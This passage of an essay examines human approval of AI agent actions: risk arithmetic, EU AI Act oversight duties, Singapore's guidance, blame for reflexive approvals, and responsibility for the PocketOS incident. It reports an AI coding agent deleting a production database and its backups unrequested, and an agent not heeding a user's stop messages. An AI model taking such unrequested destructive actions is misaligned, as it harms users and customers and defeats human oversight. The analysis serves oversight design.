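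These averages can be the same for very different situations. "90% recoverable" could mean that every accident costs $5,000 after recovery, or that nine accidents in ten cost nothing and the tenth costs the full $50,000. The expected loss is $5 either way, but a small firm with $40,000 in the bank would survive a $5,000 loss and might not survive a $50,000 one.

In the second case, a firm whose agent takes 1,000 such actions without an approver has about a 9.5% chance of at least one unrecoverable loss. The inattentive approver reduces that to 8.3%, and the attentive one to 2.0%. More than nine in ten firms without an approver would have no unrecoverable loss, and many would conclude that they had never needed an approver.

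A firm also cannot easily know that the risk is 1 in 1,000. An agent that has completed 1,000 actions without an accident could still have a true accident rate of about 3 in 1,000, which would triple every figure in the table. Recovery may be least likely when the damage is greatest. At PocketOS, the request that deleted the database also removed the backups in the same volume. A 90% recovery rate measured on small mistakes could be far too high for a large one.

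The average also combines costs that fall on different people. A software company saves the $0.50 when it removes a prompt, but its customers may bear part of the $50,000. They have not agreed to that exchange and may not know about it.

A spending limit reduces the harm from a rare bad payment more directly than an approval prompt does. If the agent's card has a limit of $2,000 a day, one bad payment can cost at most $2,000. At the same 1-in-1,000 risk, the expected loss is at most $2, even if none of the money can be recovered. A passport scan can't be limited this way because the agent either sends it or doesn't. Reviewing that request is a better use of the traveller's attention than reviewing any number of seats the agent can release for free.

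## Legal duties to enable oversight and blame for the person who approves

A company that builds an agent decides how good its approval prompts, undo commands and stop controls are, but failures in them often harm its users and their customers. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, turns some of these design decisions into legal duties. Singapore has published voluntary guidance specifically for agents. Both leave open the moral question of whether someone who approves a harmful action by reflex takes on the blame for it.

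### What the AI Act requires

The Act places most of its duties on the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses the system in its own work. Shavit and colleagues used "deployer" for the company that builds a product around a model, and that company would usually be a provider under the Act.

Article 14 covers providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The provider must enable them to:

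- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies;
- stay aware that they may rely on its output too much, a tendency known as automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces;
- intervene in its operation, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state.

The Act requires approval before each action only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law can waive this for police, migration, border and asylum work. The provider of any other high-risk agent could rely on monitoring, reversal and a stop button. That could work for an agent that sorts job applications into folders, but it would not work well for one that emails rejections, because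 nobody can reverse a rejection once the applicant has read it.

The duty is also flexible, in that oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, and the provider may build them in or specify them for the deployer to carry out. But Article 14 requires effective oversight, so a provider should not be able to satisfy the requirement about automation bias with a warning that doesn't change behaviour. Dissanayake and colleagues gave their participants a similar warning, and the participants still failed to fix most of the silent defects.

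Regulators will need a way to tell whether oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a choice between checklists, which are simple but may miss ineffective oversight, and experiments, which are expensive and depend on the setting. A checklist would pass an agent that has a prompt, a warning and a stop button, while an experiment with planted errors, like Anthropic's, would measure how often people catch the errors.

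The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. Employers must tell affected workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

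The two articles depend on each other because an employee can judge a request only if it includes the important facts and the employee has the training and time to assess them. Article 26 does not define "necessary support", but it would be hard to argue that someone who has to answer 600 requests in one morning has it.

### Which agents count as high-risk, and when

The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission says in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that the ordinary rules for AI systems and models apply to them. An agent is high-risk if it is a regulated product that needs an outside safety assessment, or a safety component of one. It is also high-risk if its provider intends it for a use listed in the Act's *Annex III* (artificialintelligenceact.eu). These uses include hiring and managing workers, grading students, scoring people's credit,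 deciding on public benefits, and many uses in policing, border control and the courts.

Risk therefore depends more on the agent's job than on its abilities. *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*, AAIF's guide for developers, gives the example of an agent that summarises internal documents. Such an agent may carry few duties under the Act, but it may become high-risk if someone connects it to hiring records and asks it to rank applicants. The European Commission gives similar examples, such as a system that checks applicants' backgrounds and gives the employer a risk score.

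An agent that tidies a private mailbox would not normally be on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, and a coding agent that works on a car rental company's database probably would not be either. The mailbox's owner would also have no deployer's duties, because the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes. Article 14 would therefore do little about incidents like those that Yue, Lemkin and Crane described.

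The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) could bring more agents within the rules. Under the draft, if a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing suggests otherwise. An agent advertised for any office task might then be high-risk, since ranking job applicants is both an office task and a high-risk use.

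The European Commission also proposes to assess linked agents as a whole, so a provider could not avoid the rules by splitting a hiring tool into one agent that scores applicants and another that contacts them. Adding a human approver would not by itself remove the high-risk label. It could only help the provider show that the system's own task is minor, for instance because it is preparatory. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

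The rules for the listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU published an amending law on 24 July postponing them, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

### Singapore's approval checkpoints

In January 2026, Singapore's government launched guidance for organisations that deploy AI agents. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the ministry's announcement, calls it the first comprehensive guide of its kind. The current version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Infocomm Media Development Authority, dates from May and gives much more detail than the AI Act about when an agent should wait for a person.

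| | EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Law, with duties from December 2027 | Voluntary guidance, available now |
| Agents covered | High-risk systems only | Any agent an organisation deploys |
| When a person should approve | Before anyone acts on a remote biometric match | Before high-stakes or irreversible actions, when the agent behaves unusually, and where users ask for it |
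| Automation bias | The provider enables overseers to stay aware of it | The organisation trains approvers and audits their decisions |

IMDA treats permanent deletions, payments and messages to others as irreversible actions that may need approval. It recommends short approval requests that make the risk clear, and suggests that approvers give written reasons for high-risk decisions. If nobody is available to approve an action, the agent should not take it. IMDA also prefers limits built into the software over instructions in a prompt, which an agent may forget, as Yue believes hers did.

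For audits, IMDA suggests tracking how often people refuse or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. It warns that a low refusal rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping. A low rate may also mean the agent rarely proposes anything harmful, so an organisation would learn more by planting a few harmful requests and counting how many its approvers catch.

One of IMDA's case studies shows how an organisation can consider people's limits before it adds an approval prompt. For each type of IT request its agent might handle, the automation company Dayos asked how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent now handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security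 changes. IMDA does not say how many errors the engineers catch.

### Does approval transfer the blame?

Suppose the mailbox owner has answered 300 requests when the agent asks to delete another batch permanently. She clicks "allow" and loses her solicitor's letters. The builder could point out that its agent asked and she agreed. The argument that this does not settle the matter has four steps:

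1. A person is answerable for failing to stop an action only if she had a fair chance to stop it.
2. If ordinary people in her position would approve the request by reflex, the approval gate did not give her a fair chance.
3. The designer knew, or should have known, that people would approve it by reflex.
4. So the gate does not by itself fulfil the designer's duty to make the agent safe enough, and her click does not by itself transfer the blame to her.

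The first step requires more than "ought implies can", since the owner could have read the request, in Vranas's broad sense of "can". The argument for the stronger standard is that we usually blame people for some fault in how they acted, such as carelessness or indifference. If almost any careful person would have made the same mistake after 300 requests, the mistake is little evidence of such a fault.

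People can be to blame even for common failings, such as speeding. But a driver can see the speedometer and slow down, whereas a tired approver doesn't choose which request she will fail to take in. She may still be to blame for carrying on when she knew she had stopped reading, which is closer to speeding.

The second step is a factual claim that is true of some gates but not others. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early in a session. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, however, the volunteers who saw the most informative display refused about three quarters of the harmful requests. An approver who had time to read a clear display but ignored it could not use this argument.

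Builders find it harder to deny the third step as evidence accumulates. Researchers had documented habituation to browser warnings long before AI agents existed, and Anthropic has now published results for permission prompts. A builder that adds a similar stream of prompts today can't reasonably expect users to read them all.

A builder might still do enough by combining a weak gate with a 30-day undo, or by removing the permanent-delete operation. The harm that a weak gate prevents should also count in its favor. The owner and the builder can both be at fault, because blaming one does not necessarily reduce the other's blame.

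### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, people often blame the nearest operator. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares that operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. But the operator who takes the blame protects the technology's reputation rather than a person.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. Operators thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but Elish points out that the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a key tank, and that managers had ignored recurring problems with a filter.

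The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 is closer to an approval gate. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot returned control to the pilots, and they raised the plane's nose when they should have lowered it. All 228 people on board died. Airbus knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but this plane still had the old ones. Under the certification rules Elish describes, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. By that standard, only the pilots could have failed. Similarly, if a builder specifies that its agent must get approval before deleting anything, the agent meets that specification even when the person approves by reflex.

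Elish's third case is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault, but did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Investigators later reported that Uber's software had misidentified the pedestrian and that the car's built-in emergency braking was off in self-driving mode.

These three accidents show that the pattern exists, but not how common it is. The operators were not blameless. Elish accepts that operators' actions made the Three Mile Island accident worse, and writes that the Air France pilots should have had the knowledge and time to recover. Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine, which gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Newspapers blamed the computer, perhaps because investigators had traced the accidents to the manufacturer before the papers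 reported them. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly when an accident attracts publicity before anyone has investigated it.

Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, but perceptions can affect liability because people who think an accident was their own fault may not use their legal rights. Yue blamed herself, although the software probably could not recognise her stop messages. A permission prompt makes it even easier to blame the user than in Elish's cases, because the software can record exactly when the user clicked "allow" without recording how little information the screen showed.

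### Green's critique of oversight policies

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School of Public Policy, objects more broadly to laws that rely on human overseers. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 such policies and finds two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot do the oversight these policies expect of them. Second, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable, because agencies and vendors can say that a person is in charge. When something goes wrong, the blame tends to fall on that person, who is often a junior employee.

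Green proposes moving the main burden from individual overseers to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the justification and decide whether to accept it. Spatola (2026) raises a similar concern about American policy in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, questioning the assumption that a human reviewer preserves accountability.

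One reply is that better conditions can make people better overseers, and the results from Hossain and colleagues support this. Workload is one condition that an employer can change. In Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green says that people overseeing Gmail account bans "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review. Evidence that oversight can improve is compatible with Green's proposal, since an agency that has improved its oversight should be able to provide the evidence.

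Green's remedy is designed for governments, and no public body will review one person's decision to connect an agent to a mailbox. The closest equivalent may be for builders to publish how many dangerous actions ordinary users catch with each kind of approval prompt, and how many harmless ones they refuse. Article 14 could encourage this for high-risk agents if regulators ask for evidence that oversight works rather than accepting a list of features.

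### Objections from choice, duty and foresight

The argument about blame seems weakest when users turn the prompts off themselves. About half of Claude Code's active users have chosen to write rules that approve some shell commands in advance. An adult who understands a risk and accepts it takes on some responsibility. Anthropic recommends bypass mode only in isolated environments, so if a programmer switches it on and gives the agent access to a live database, she probably bears most of the blame for a deletion.

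Other choices are less informed. If a smoke alarm goes off whenever someone makes toast, its manufacturer should expect people to take out the battery. Likewise, a builder whose agent shows hundreds of approval prompts a day, each with a "don't ask again" option, should expect people to choose that option. Someone who chooses it may not realise how much it will later allow the agent to do. She also can't consent for her customers, whose records the agent may delete.

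Another objection is that professionals such as pilots, doctors and engineers accept a higher duty of care than other people do. American aviation rules, for example, make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. Passengers benefit from such a rule because one person knows that the final decision is hers. It also seems reasonable to ask more of a database engineer than of someone tidying a mailbox.

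The standard should then be what an ordinary engineer could do, and training has not removed the problem. Anthropic's testers were professionals, and in the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers of safety-critical systems often reported approving less carefully than others did. A professional's duty may therefore apply mostly before the approval prompt appears. She can limit the agent's access, test the backups and tell her employer when she has more requests than she can judge. If she warns her employer and it does nothing, Article 26's requirement to support her suggests that the employer has failed in its duty too.

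A person can also be responsible in the pilot's sense without being to blame. A pilot may have to explain a crash and accept an investigation even if nobody could have prevented the crash. An approver can likewise owe an explanation without having done anything wrong.

The argument requires designers to expect that people will stop reading a long series of mostly harmless requests, whatever the agent is doing. It does not require them to foresee every use of a general-purpose agent. If a user connects the agent to a homemade tool labelled "sync" that actually erases a disk, no designer could have put the right warning in the prompt, so the blame belongs mainly with whoever made or connected the tool. Article 14 of the AI Act sets a similar limit, covering a system's intended purpose and its reasonably foreseeable misuse.

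### Sharing responsibility at PocketOS

The loss of PocketOS's database shows why it can be a mistake to look for a single culprit. Crane (the founder), Cursor (which made the coding tool) and Railway (which hosted the database) each controlled something that could have made the deletion less harmful.

| | What it could have done | What counts in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Crane | Kept the powerful token where the agent could not read it, and kept a recent backup elsewhere | By his account, nothing warned him how much the token could do |
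| Cursor | Had the agent stop before a deletion nobody had requested, and shown what the volume contained | It could not easily know what a string of letters and digits meant at Railway |
| Railway | Given API deletions the same 48-hour delay as deletions in its dashboard | Its documentation warned that they were permanent, and it recovered the data |

Anthropic, whose model chose the deletion, also shares some responsibility.

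Railway arguably had the strongest duty to act. A delay before deletion would have protected all its customers, whether the mistake came from an agent, a script or an engineer. An earlier customer had already lost a database in the same way. Crane could protect only his own company, and Cursor would have needed to understand the deletion commands of many hosting companies. Railway later added the delay, so it was feasible, though the company may not have understood the danger as clearly beforehand.

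If Cursor had asked Crane for approval and he had clicked "allow" without being able to tell which database the command would delete, the three companies could have cited his approval, and many people would probably have blamed him. But his click would have changed very little about who was at fault. Crane would still have been careless with the token, Railway would still have offered no delay, and the prompt would not have shown what he was about to lose.

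The car rental firms had no control over any of this, and they needed their booking records no matter who was to blame for the loss. PocketOS was their supplier, so Crane owed them help and an explanation. He accepted that obligation, but doing so did not make him solely responsible for the deletion.
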